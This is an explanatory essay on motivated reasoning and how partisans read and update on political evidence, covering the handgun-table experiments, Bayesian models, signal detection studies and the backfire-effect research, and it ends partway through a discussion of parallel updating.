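# Group identity, evidence and online political argument, and what changes when the persuader is an AI

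## What the question asks and how belief change is measured

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe about public affairs, or which policies they support. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied it for decades, mostly with human speakers. Chatbots built on large language models now argue about politics too, and researchers measure their effect with much the same tools. The common view of online political argument as a contest between tribes combines several distinct claims: people argue for their side, group identity decides what they accept, and evidence changes nobody's mind. An exchange over gun laws from June 2025 helps to separate these claims.

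That month the emergency physician Jeremy Faust and colleagues published a study of children killed by guns in the United States. According to Scientific American's *New Map Shows How Gun Deaths of Children Have Increased in States*, they compared deaths before and after *McDonald v. City of Chicago*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision after which many states loosened their gun ownership rules. They grouped the states as strict, permissive or most permissive. In *Pediatric firearm deaths linked to permissive state gun laws*, an announcement from Faust's own hospital system, Mass General Brigham, Faust said there were over 7,400 more deaths than expected and that deaths from other causes showed no similar change. Within days the gun-rights site Bearing Arms responded with *More Reasons to Doubt Study Claiming Permissive Gun Laws Endanger Kids* (2025). Its writer, who had worked from press reports,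 looked forward to the rebuttal ("And boy, are we about to have some fun") and accused Scientific American of pushing one party's narrative.

The claim that "identity drives it, not evidence" could mean three things about this exchange: that people enter such arguments out of loyalty or for sport, not to find anything out; that they read the evidence unfairly once they are in; or that nobody's beliefs move. None of these claims implies the others. The Bearing Arms writer plainly enjoyed the fight, but that does not make the criticism wrong. A person can give a study too little weight because of what it concludes and still shift a little towards it. A fair reader may not shift at all if they had already read the study.

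Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* notes that Faust's team graded states using scores from three groups that campaign for gun control: the Giffords Law Center, Everytown for Gun Safety and Brady. Faust, as an academic, would also not claim that the study showed causation, though the pattern was worrying. A fair reader could rate the study lower for either reason, regardless of whom it helps.

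### Motivated reasoning and identity-protective cognition

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, whether or not it is accurate. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the account that most later work builds on. Kunda separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support the answer they want. They feel objective because they do not notice that another goal would have brought other beliefs to mind. But evidence still limits what they can believe, because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When strong arguments point the other way, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

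(Kunda's own usage covers accuracy goals as well. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, observe that researchers now usually keep the term for cases where a directional goal dominates.)

Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has done the most to develop the idea for politics. Kahan points out in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) that an ordinary citizen's beliefs about concealed handguns have practically no effect on gun policy or crime, but may considerably affect how the citizen's friends regard them. He therefore thinks it can be perfectly rational for an individual to believe what the group believes.

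This is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, in which people credit evidence according to what they already believe. The two usually occur together, because the group has also shaped those existing beliefs, but unfamiliar topics make it possible to tell them apart. People who have never thought about nanotechnology have no belief to confirm, yet in experiments that Kahan cites, they split along cultural lines after reading about its risks.

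### Bayes' rule and where the weight of evidence comes from

To say that someone misreads evidence, one needs some picture of reading it well. The usual picture is Bayesian updating, which in odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1:1 and 80% gives 4:1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false.

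Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that permissive gun laws raise child deaths. Both then read a report that supports this claim. One thinks the source is right 80% of the time, so the report had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 4, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1 and this reader correctly ends at 80%. The other thinks the source is right 55% of the time, so the ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2, and this reader ends at 55%, which is also correct.

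People's starting beliefs matter as much. A third reader who trusts the source as much as the first, but begins at odds of 1:10 (about 9%), ends at 4:10 (about 29%). A yes-or-no survey would miss this large change.

Kahan uses a similar calculation to criticize a whole class of experiments. In the example, three Democrats and three Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all six give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had already seen the study and adjusted their beliefs, so they don't adjust them again. The third starts at 1% and rises to 3%. The Democrats start at 67%, 91% and 33%, and rise to 86%, 97% and 60%. The gap between the two parties' average beliefs grows from about 38 points to about 55, even though nobody has shown any bias.

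Bayes' rule leaves open where the ratio comes from. In Kahan's model of politically motivated reasoning, it comes from the fit between the conclusion and the group. A reader whose friends favour gun control gives Faust's study a 4; a reader whose friends oppose it gives the same study a 1.2; had the study come out the other way, they would have traded numbers. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes the same idea as an extra term:

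posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is always 1 for a Bayesian, but for a motivated reasoner it is above 1 when the conclusion is attractive and below 1 when it is not.

### Why motive and distrust look alike

The two readers who differed only in how far they trusted the source ended at 80% and 55%. Starting from even odds, the two who differed only in what their friends think would end at the same two figures. An observer who sees only the beliefs before and after cannot tell which pair differed in trust and which differed in their friends' views.

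Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem and argue that it undercuts most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. The problem remains even when everyone sees the same message. In one experiment they discuss, a statement of the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have been protecting a belief, or they may have heard a good deal about climate scientists and come to distrust them. Even backfire, a change of belief in the direction opposite to the evidence, can occur without motivated reasoning. For example, a person who overhears a well-informed opponent advising the opponent's own supporters may sensibly do the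 reverse. Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. Telling distrust from motivated reasoning matters in practice because a distrustful reader needs a source they find credible, while a motivated one needs a reason to want accuracy or a version of the conclusion that does not threaten their group.

One might reply that the distrust is motivated. In an experiment that Kahan describes, people judged whether a highly credentialed scientist was really an expert, and their answers depended heavily on whether the scientist had taken the usual position of their own cultural group. This gives the reply some support but doesn't settle the question, because someone confident about the facts has an ordinary reason to doubt the competence of an expert who denies them.

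The observer's task gets harder when readers are unsure how far to trust a source. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View* builds on earlier formal work showing that two Bayesians with entangled beliefs can see the same evidence and move apart. Suppose two readers begin at 50% on the gun-law claim, and both think the outlet reporting the study is either good (right 80% of the time) or so slanted that it is wrong 80% of the time. A reader who is 90% sure the outlet is good should expect this report with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% if the claim is true and 26% if it is false, so that reader's belief in the claim rises to 74%. For a reader who gives the outlet only a 25% chance of being good, those probabilities are 35% and 65%, so belief in the claim falls to 35%.

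Freeborn and colleagues use a simpler chain, in which evidence bears on a mediating belief ("the source is reliable"), which in turn bears on the claim. After people see the evidence, their disagreement over the claim equals their disagreement over the mediating belief multiplied by the difference that belief makes to the claim. If two people are 50 points apart on reliability, and reliability adds 60 points to confidence in the claim, they will be 30 points apart on the claim. The chain can widen a gap, but it cannot by itself move people's beliefs in opposite directions. That can happen only if the meaning of the evidence depends on the mediating belief, as it does for the two readers of the outlet.

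Their real-world case is the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. Before the testimony, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, that had fallen to 22%, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Either entangled beliefs or plain motivated reasoning could produce those figures, and we can't tell which from the polls.

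### What kind of experiment could tell them apart

Kahan stresses in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project that people keeping their opinions after reading the other side is not enough to show the influence of group identity, because strong prior beliefs would have the same effect. Kahan proposes giving different people the same evidence, randomly varying whether crediting it suits their group, and seeing whether the weight they give it changes. In one such experiment, people watched a film of a protest. Some believed that the demonstrators opposed abortion, others that they were gay-rights advocates. Viewers with the same values disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked or screamed at pedestrians, depending on which protest they thought they were watching.

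That is striking because viewers didn't have to trust a source to watch a film. But they may also have had expectations about how each kind of protester behaves, which are different from motives. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object more generally, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, that switching a study's conclusion, or the party that endorses it, often changes other things that affect reasoning along with the motive. Experiments in which partisans interpret a table of figures on gun control have the same problem.

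Researchers can also vary participants' goals directly. In one study that Druckman and McGrath single out, about an American energy law, researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their position on the law. Party endorsements had no effect on the second group. The weakness of this approach is that people asked to defend their party may give survey answers that favor it without believing them.

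Thaler designed an experiment that almost completely removes the innocent explanations. Participants first answered a factual question with a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the American murder rate for 2008 and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants then saw a message saying that the true answer was above, or below, their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to say how likely it was to have come from the source that was always right. Because they considered "above" and "below" equally probable, either message was as likely to come from one source as from the other, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Strong prior beliefs and ordinary stubbornness about changing one's mind should therefore make no difference, which leaves only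 the motive factor.

Participants, who earned more for accurate judgements, rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, including gun laws, and again in a replication a year later. Half the participants could revise their guesses, and they followed the message more often if it favoured their party. This is hard to explain as cheering for their side, because people who wanted to cheer could have done so in their first guess. However, the participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Kahan suspects that the conservatives there are not typical. Thaler also acknowledges that the same result could appear if people's first guesses leaned against their own party. Still, this is about as clear a demonstration as the field has that people are motivated to believe what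 suits their party. It does not measure how far real evidence would move the same people, because the messages were designed to carry no information.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) uses another test, comparing people's revised beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) varies the order in which people receive information, which should not affect a Bayesian's final belief.

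### Units of persuasion

Most persuasion experiments measure how far a message changes people's views, without examining their motives. Typically, participants rate their agreement with a claim or policy from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some to read the message and others, the control group, to read nothing or something irrelevant. If those who read the message average 55 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 5 percentage points, which is a 10 percent increase over the control group's average. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the message is the only systematic difference between them.

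Asking the same people before and after, with no control group, is less reliable because their opinions may drift or respond to the news in the meantime. People who have just stated a view may also feel obliged to deny that anything has changed it. Kahan reports this objection to the 1979 death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper.

When studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the control group to above roughly 58% of the group.

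How many points a belief moves depends on where it started as well as on how fairly the person reads the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 takes someone from 50% to 80%, but takes someone at 1% only to about 4%. Firm opponents can therefore give the evidence its full weight and still shift only slightly. Averages also hide how the change is spread across people, since an average shift of 5 points could come from everyone moving by 5 points or from one person in ten moving by 50 and the rest not moving.

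## Whether group identity distorts how people read evidence

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave people a small table of invented figures about a ban on concealed handguns. They wanted to know why the public stays divided over facts that scientists have studied well. One possible explanation is that many people cannot follow the science, in which case those who are good with numbers should agree with each other more than everyone else does. Identity-protective cognition predicts that they should disagree more, because they are better at finding support for what their group believes.

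### The handgun table

The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment in the spring of 2013. The participants answered nine word problems that measured numeracy, meaning the ability and the inclination to reason with numbers. Each also read about one fictional study. Some read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Others read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban, counting how many had a rise or a fall in crime over the next year.

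Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reused the problem and give the counts. Participants saw only the four counts, without the totals or percentages:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Total | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 16% |

The question was whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall, or more likely to see it rise, than cities without one. Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25%) and in 21 of the 128 cities without one (16%), so the correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall.

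Both obvious shortcuts give the wrong answer. Someone who reads only the top row sees that, among cities with a ban, crime rose in about three times as many as it fell in, but overlooks that crime may have been rising everywhere. Someone who reads only the first column sees 223 increases in cities with a ban and 107 in cities without one, but overlooks that there were more than twice as many cities with a ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that these shortcuts would fail. They also gave some participants the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise.

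A person can read the table correctly and still think that gun bans are useless, since the cities that pass them may differ from other cities in many ways. The experiment therefore measures whether people understand a piece of evidence, not whether it persuades them.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream problem, which about three quarters of the most numerate tenth got right. Only 57% of that group got the handgun ban problem right.

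This happened because numeracy helped partisans only when the right answer suited them. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who solved seven of the numeracy problems with people who solved three. For a conservative Republican, the higher score raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points when the table showed crime rising under the ban, but by only 3 points when it showed crime falling. For a liberal Democrat, the higher score added 32 points when crime fell and 11 when crime rose. The 3-point and 11-point increases are too small to distinguish from zero. As a result, the gap between partisans looking at the same table was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate.

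Kahan and colleagues think this happens because people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both see the table above, which at first glance seems to show that bans raise crime. The Republican likes that answer and stops there, however good at arithmetic. The Democrat dislikes it and looks again, but only a numerate Democrat will work out the proportions and find the mistake. This account, known as motivated numeracy, fits the results better than the simpler idea that partisans pick their own side's answer without looking at the figures. If they did that, less numerate people would have done as well as more numerate people whenever the right answer suited them, but they did much worse.

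However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been very small. Prior beliefs are again a rival explanation, since someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime has reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever group they belong to. Participants of average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the table showed crime rising under the ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest this was because many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work.

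### Replications and the dispute over samples

Other researchers soon tried to reproduce the result, mostly without success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that succeeded, in Australia, six papers that failed to reproduce the result, and three with mixed results. One of the mixed cases was a replication with 3,000 participants by Persson and colleagues, who had published their analysis plan in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, they found no general interaction between politics and numeracy.

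Kahan and Peters replied that the replications might have failed because of their samples. Many relied on small groups of people who were easy to recruit, and these may not contain enough typical Democrats and Republicans. The reply was reasonable, because testing whether numeracy *changes* the effect of politics takes many more people than testing whether politics has an effect at all. If the sample has few numerate conservatives, or unusual ones, the test can easily miss a real difference.

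Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits Americans at random instead of taking volunteers, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Their sample of 2,355 people was about twice the size of the original. Each participant received one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes) and a table with the same numbers Kahan and colleagues had used.

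Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, by about the same amount whether the result was welcome (a coefficient of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original finding. Whether the result suited participants' politics made a difference of 19 points among those with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest. The contrast between those two figures was not statistically significant, so it does not show that numeracy reduces the bias. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either.

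This is strong evidence against motivated numeracy, at least for this task, and good evidence for the simpler claim that identity affects how people read data. The obvious rival explanation is that participants were relying on what they already believed about the policy. Stagnaro and colleagues had asked about those beliefs, and controlling for them reduced the effect of identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. Some of the remaining 8 points may still come from beliefs, because a Republican and a Democrat who give the same answer about one policy will usually differ on related matters that the survey did not cover.

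Yu and Opfer, by contrast, found that party and ideology did not produce motivated numeracy. Their 1,000 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, saw either the handgun problem or the skin cream problem. In an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer sorted people by what they had believed about the ban or the cream before seeing the figures. Numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their beliefs, even for the skin cream, which no political party has a position on. This suggests that people were protecting their beliefs, whatever the subject, and that group loyalty had little to do with it.

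There are reasons to put less weight on this study than on the one by Stagnaro and colleagues. Participants' accuracy was almost exactly what guessing would produce. In both versions where the right answer was "decrease", the more numerate participants did worse than the less numerate, which is hard to explain if people were working through the problem. Politics was weakly related to beliefs about gun control in this sample, so party was a poor guide to who would dislike the result. Still, the skin cream finding is a useful warning that researchers who use only political topics can mistake a general attachment to one's own opinions for a political one.

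### Giving people a new identity

Statistical controls cannot fully separate what partisans want from what they know. A Democrat may accept a flattering claim about a Democratic president because they read an article that a Republican never saw. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, got around this by giving people a new identity.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which more than 600 Americans took a fake personality test that supposedly determined whether they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers assigned the teams at random, so on average both teams knew the same amount about the two countries. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favoured Spain, such as "Spain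 has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others favoured Greece.

Hubeny and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates two things that an ordinary test score mixes together. *Truth sensitivity* is how well a person can tell true claims from false ones. The *acceptance threshold* is how plausible a claim has to seem before the person accepts it. In the standard version, researchers calculate both from the share of true claims and the share of false claims that someone accepts:

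sensitivity = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

threshold = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

A member of Team Spain might accept 84% of the true claims that favour Spain and 50% of the false ones, but only 50% of the true claims that favour Greece and 16% of the false ones. Sensitivity is 1 for both countries (1 − 0 for Spain and 0 − (−1) for Greece), while the threshold is −0.5 for Spain and +0.5 for Greece. If half the claims are true, this person gets 67% of the answers right for each country, so a test score would not reveal the bias. It appears only in the kind of mistakes the person makes, which are mostly believing false claims that favour Spain and rejecting true claims that favour Greece.

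Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of shift in two experiments with 1,411 participants in total. People had a lower threshold for accepting claims that suited their team, although the teams did not differ in what they already knew. Because participants had joined their teams only a few minutes earlier, the result cannot be explained by team members having read different things, which is the usual alternative explanation for partisan differences. The result is also a little surprising, because people do not risk losing friends over their answers to questions such as how many Greeks have won a Nobel Prize.

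The experiment shows that identity alone can change what people accept, but not how much of the difference between real Democrats and real Republicans comes from identity. Lifelong loyalty to a party could have a much stronger effect than membership of Team Spain. But real partisans also know more about politics than most Americans know about Spain and Greece, so they have less opportunity to guess in their own side's favor.

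People often seem to believe claims that suit their side when they are unsure of the facts, and to endorse such claims without believing them when they know better. Earlier experiments give some support to the suspicion that partisan answers are insincere, because bias about published statistics and debunked headlines often shrinks considerably when people have an incentive to be accurate. But in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) argue that claims people have never seen before are different, because people have no knowledge to fall back on. In three experiments, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged 20 politically sensitive statements, and incentives for accuracy did not remove their tendency to believe the convenient ones. Thaler's participants, who also earned more for accurate judgements, behaved in the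 same way.

### Whether careful thinkers are more biased

How people judge a piece of evidence is not always a good guide to what they believe afterwards. In a 1987 experiment described by Tappin and colleagues, Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticized the research more than other people did, but they still became substantially more worried that they would get the disease. If Kunda had asked only about the quality of the research, these women would have seemed closed to the evidence.

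In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs directly and compared them with what Bayes' rule requires. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Half would favour Democrats if true, and half Republicans. Participants rated how likely each statement was to be true, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two thirds of the time. Later they rated each statement again.

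A correct signal is twice as likely as an incorrect one, so the likelihood ratio for TRUE is 2. Someone who starts at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which a TRUE signal should double to 3 to 1, or 75%. If they end at 80%, they have gone 5 points too far. Someone with a political bias would be expected to go too far when the signal suits their party and not far enough when it doesn't.

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers that people can avoid by stopping to think. Kahan had used the same test in 2013 to argue that reflective people are *more* partisan. In that study, he told some participants that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on the test, and told others that sceptics do. Liberals and conservatives then disagreed about whether the test was valid, and those who had scored highest on it disagreed the most.

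Tappin and colleagues found a similar pattern. High scorers moved further than low scorers in response to signals that suited their party and less far in response to signals that did not. But high scorers were close to Bayes' rule for both kinds of signal. Low scorers were further from it and, oddly, moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones. Without that benchmark, the difference between the groups would look like a clear case of clever people being more biased.

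Participants in the first study may not have believed the two-thirds figure, so in a second study, with 1,004 people, Tappin and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often the signals were right and calculated a separate benchmark for each person. Almost everyone now changed their beliefs less than their own estimate implied they should. High scorers again came closer to the benchmark and responded to welcome and unwelcome signals in much the same way. Reflection and accuracy were modestly but consistently related across both studies.

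This isn't enough to conclude that partisans read evidence fairly. The statements were partisan, but as Tappin and colleagues acknowledge, none concerned an entrenched issue like gun control. The signals also left people little to interpret. In the first study, participants knew exactly how reliable the word TRUE was, whereas someone reading a table has to decide how closely to examine it, and someone reading a newspaper has to decide how much to trust it. Thaler's messages were just as short, but people had to judge whether the source was honest, and their judgments were biased. A plausible explanation for both results is that people treat evidence fairly when its strength is obvious but favour their own side when they have to judge its strength themselves.

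More recent work mostly agrees with Tappin and colleagues on the narrower question of whether careful thinkers are more biased. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in Britain. People favoured messages that suited their views, on both political and non-political topics. Any link between this bias and cognitive control (the ability to override a first impulse) was probably small. On political topics, more reflective people were more likely to show less bias than more, but the results for a different measure of control, the ability to suppress a response, were inconclusive.

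*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* applies signal detection to 15 traits, such as open-mindedness and belief in conspiracies. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at telling true from false, but none of the traits was reliably linked to how far people favoured their own side. This matches what Stagnaro and colleagues found with the tables, where numerate people made fewer mistakes but gained the same advantage as everyone else when the result suited them.

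### Promoting weak evidence

So far, the evidence of bias has mostly concerned people resisting information they dislike, and a Bayesian can often defend that resistance. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) looked instead at whether people give weak information too much weight when it supports what they want to believe. This is harder to defend, because a strong prior belief can justify doubting a surprising study but not treating a single anecdote as proof.

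In one experiment, people were more likely to count a doctor's eyewitness account of a shooting in a shop as evidence if it fitted their attitude to guns. In one version of the account, a man with a licence to carry a concealed handgun shot the shop assistant. In the other, the assistant had the licence and shot an armed robber. Other participants read about a large study of crime in several hundred cities instead. Everyone had to say whether what they had read was evidence that a logical person would use to decide if gun bans make communities safer.

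Three further experiments used several kinds of weak information, including a pastor's opinion and a public opinion poll. Jettinghoff published predictions in advance for two of them, both about taxing the rich. These two also included a proper economic study. In the first, people counted as evidence 34% of all the information that suited them and 17% of the information that did not. In the second, the figures were 46% and 32%. People discounted unwelcome science and were also readier to count weak information as evidence when it suited them, but the discounting was the larger effect.

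An anecdote could technically count as a tiny piece of evidence, but the people who called it evidence apparently thought it was stronger than that. When Jettinghoff asked for quality ratings from 0 to 4, they gave it about 2.0 on average, not far below the 2.4 that people gave to scientific studies they accepted.

Bayesian reasoning can justify the response to the pastor better than the response to the shooting. If I am confident that higher taxes help the economy, a pastor who says so seems right to me, and so a little more likely to be well informed. But one incident in one shop reveals almost nothing about crime across a country, no matter who witnessed it. The anecdote result was also less stable. People promoted anecdotes in the first three experiments, but not clearly in the fourth. Jettinghoff also sorted people by their attitudes to guns and taxes, not by party, so the experiments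 support motivated reasoning in general more than they support identity-protective cognition.

A simple sorting task weakened the effect. Before seeing any of the information, half of the participants in the two tax experiments sorted general types of source, such as "an opinion poll" or "a large economic study", into evidence and non-evidence, without knowing which side each would support. Afterwards they no longer overrated weak information that suited them. They still discounted unwelcome economic studies, as one would expect if part of that discounting is ordinary doubt about surprising results. The overall reduction in bias was clear in the first experiment and marginal in the second.

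*Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026) describes another pattern that is hard to fit into a Bayesian account. In five experiments with 7,040 participants, people read scientific abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome the conclusion was. Those offended by the conclusion were more likely to agree with contradictory complaints, such as that the samples were too small and that anecdotes are more informative than data, or that the researchers were unintelligent and that they were crafty manipulators. Someone who distrusted the study for one of these reasons would not need the opposite reason too. Some participants were probably expressing general disapproval by agreeing with anything negative on the list, but in that case too, their stated objections were not why they rejected the study.

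### How large the effect is

The best estimate of how much identity affects the way people read data comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, because they had the most representative sample and took prior beliefs into account. They found that people were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result was welcome. Thaler's similar figure measures how likely people thought a message was to be true, so the match is partly a coincidence. Both effects are far too small to support the idea that partisans cannot see evidence against their own side. Kahan and colleagues point out that very few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for instance, and the effect should not arise on topics like that.

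The claim that intelligent partisans are the most biased, because they use their intelligence to defend their group, has failed. It rested heavily on the handgun table result, which did not replicate in the kind of sample its supporters had asked for. In American surveys, educated and scientifically literate partisans do disagree more than others about climate change, fracking and several other issues, which is what made the claim attractive. But they may have read more of their own side's arguments, or know better which position their party takes. Neither explanation requires them to reason worse than other people about new evidence.

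This changes what we should expect from better education. Kahan and colleagues argued that teaching people to reason about numbers could not end political conflict over facts, and their experiment suggested it might even make the conflict worse. The later results suggest that such teaching would help Democrats and Republicans equally but leave the gap of 8 or 9 points between welcome and unwelcome results roughly unchanged. Clearer presentation may help as much. When Yu and Opfer drew the same figures as shaded lines of equal length instead of printing them in a table, correct answers rose from 43% to 56%, and the improvement was no smaller for people who disliked the answer.

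## How far opposing evidence moves partisans

The bias of 8 or 9 percentage points in how partisans read data doesn't show how far evidence moves their beliefs, or in which direction. For some years, the best-known answer was that opposing evidence strengthened those beliefs.

### The backfire effect

This answer comes mainly from *When Corrections Fail*, by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010). The paper describes an experiment in autumn 2005 with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed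 such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American forces arrived.

Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome claim may end up with more reasons for their old view in mind than they started with.

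Only 33 participants were conservatives, so if they split evenly between the two versions, the jump amounts to about five people. The wording may also have contributed. Someone who was sure the weapons existed and then learned that nobody had found any might well conclude that Saddam Hussein had hidden them.

When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment the next spring with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe the weapons had existed. A correction to Bush's claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire, raising conservatives' agreement with the claim from 36% to 67%. A third correction explained that Bush had limited federal money for stem cell research but had not banned the research. It persuaded conservatives and centrists but had no clear effect on liberals, the group expected to resist it.

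Nyhan, one of the original researchers, complains in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that journalists turned this mixed record into a general law. He now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice", mainly because of a much larger replication by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter. Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and saw backfire in one, according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018). A few findings of backfire have held up better. In two studies, correcting myths about vaccines made people who already disliked vaccines less willing to get vaccinated.

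### Guns, wages and the death penalty

Guess and Coppock tested whether arguments and data on three disputed policies would backfire. They surveyed people's views, then invited them back for a second survey, where they randomly assigned the evidence each person saw.

The gun control experiment began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, and used a national sample of 2,122 Americans. Some participants saw graphs from an invented academic article showing that gun laws reduced gun deaths and assaults, some saw graphs showing that the laws increased them, and the rest saw no graphs. In the second experiment, 1,170 workers on Mechanical Turk watched two videos about the minimum wage. In the third, 683 people with firm views on the death penalty read two invented research reports on whether it reduces crime. This third experiment updated a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and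 Lepper, in which students said that mixed evidence had made their views more extreme.

The people most likely to show backfire are those who saw evidence against their own position:

| Measure | Opponents who saw evidence in favour | Supporters who saw evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws | +2 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Preferred federal minimum wage | +$0.60 | −$1.70 |
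| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7), per report | +0.31 | −0.36 |

All six groups moved towards the evidence. The 2-point change on guns is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 60-cent change is borderline. The wage figures compare people who watched two videos from the other side with people who watched one from each side. Across all three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 such estimates, including for people who saw evidence they agreed with, and 23 were in the expected direction.

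Views on four specific gun policies, combined into one scale, barely changed in either direction, perhaps because participants had just spent two weeks hearing about guns. Averages can also hide a minority who move away from the evidence. If there were many such people, answers should have spread out more among those who saw evidence. This generally did not happen on guns or the death penalty but sometimes did on the minimum wage, though it would also happen if everyone moved toward the evidence by different amounts.

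### Why the gap survives

Reading two reports in favour of the death penalty, rather than two against it, shifted supporters and opponents in the same direction and by almost the same amount, about one point on the seven-point belief scale. Political scientists call this parallel updating.

Suppose one group thinks there is a 30% chance that a gun law reduces crime, and another thinks there is a 70% chance. Both read a study that favours the law, and both move up by 5 points, to 35% and 75%. The groups are still 40 points apart, so a pollster who measured only the gap would wrongly conclude that the study had no effect.

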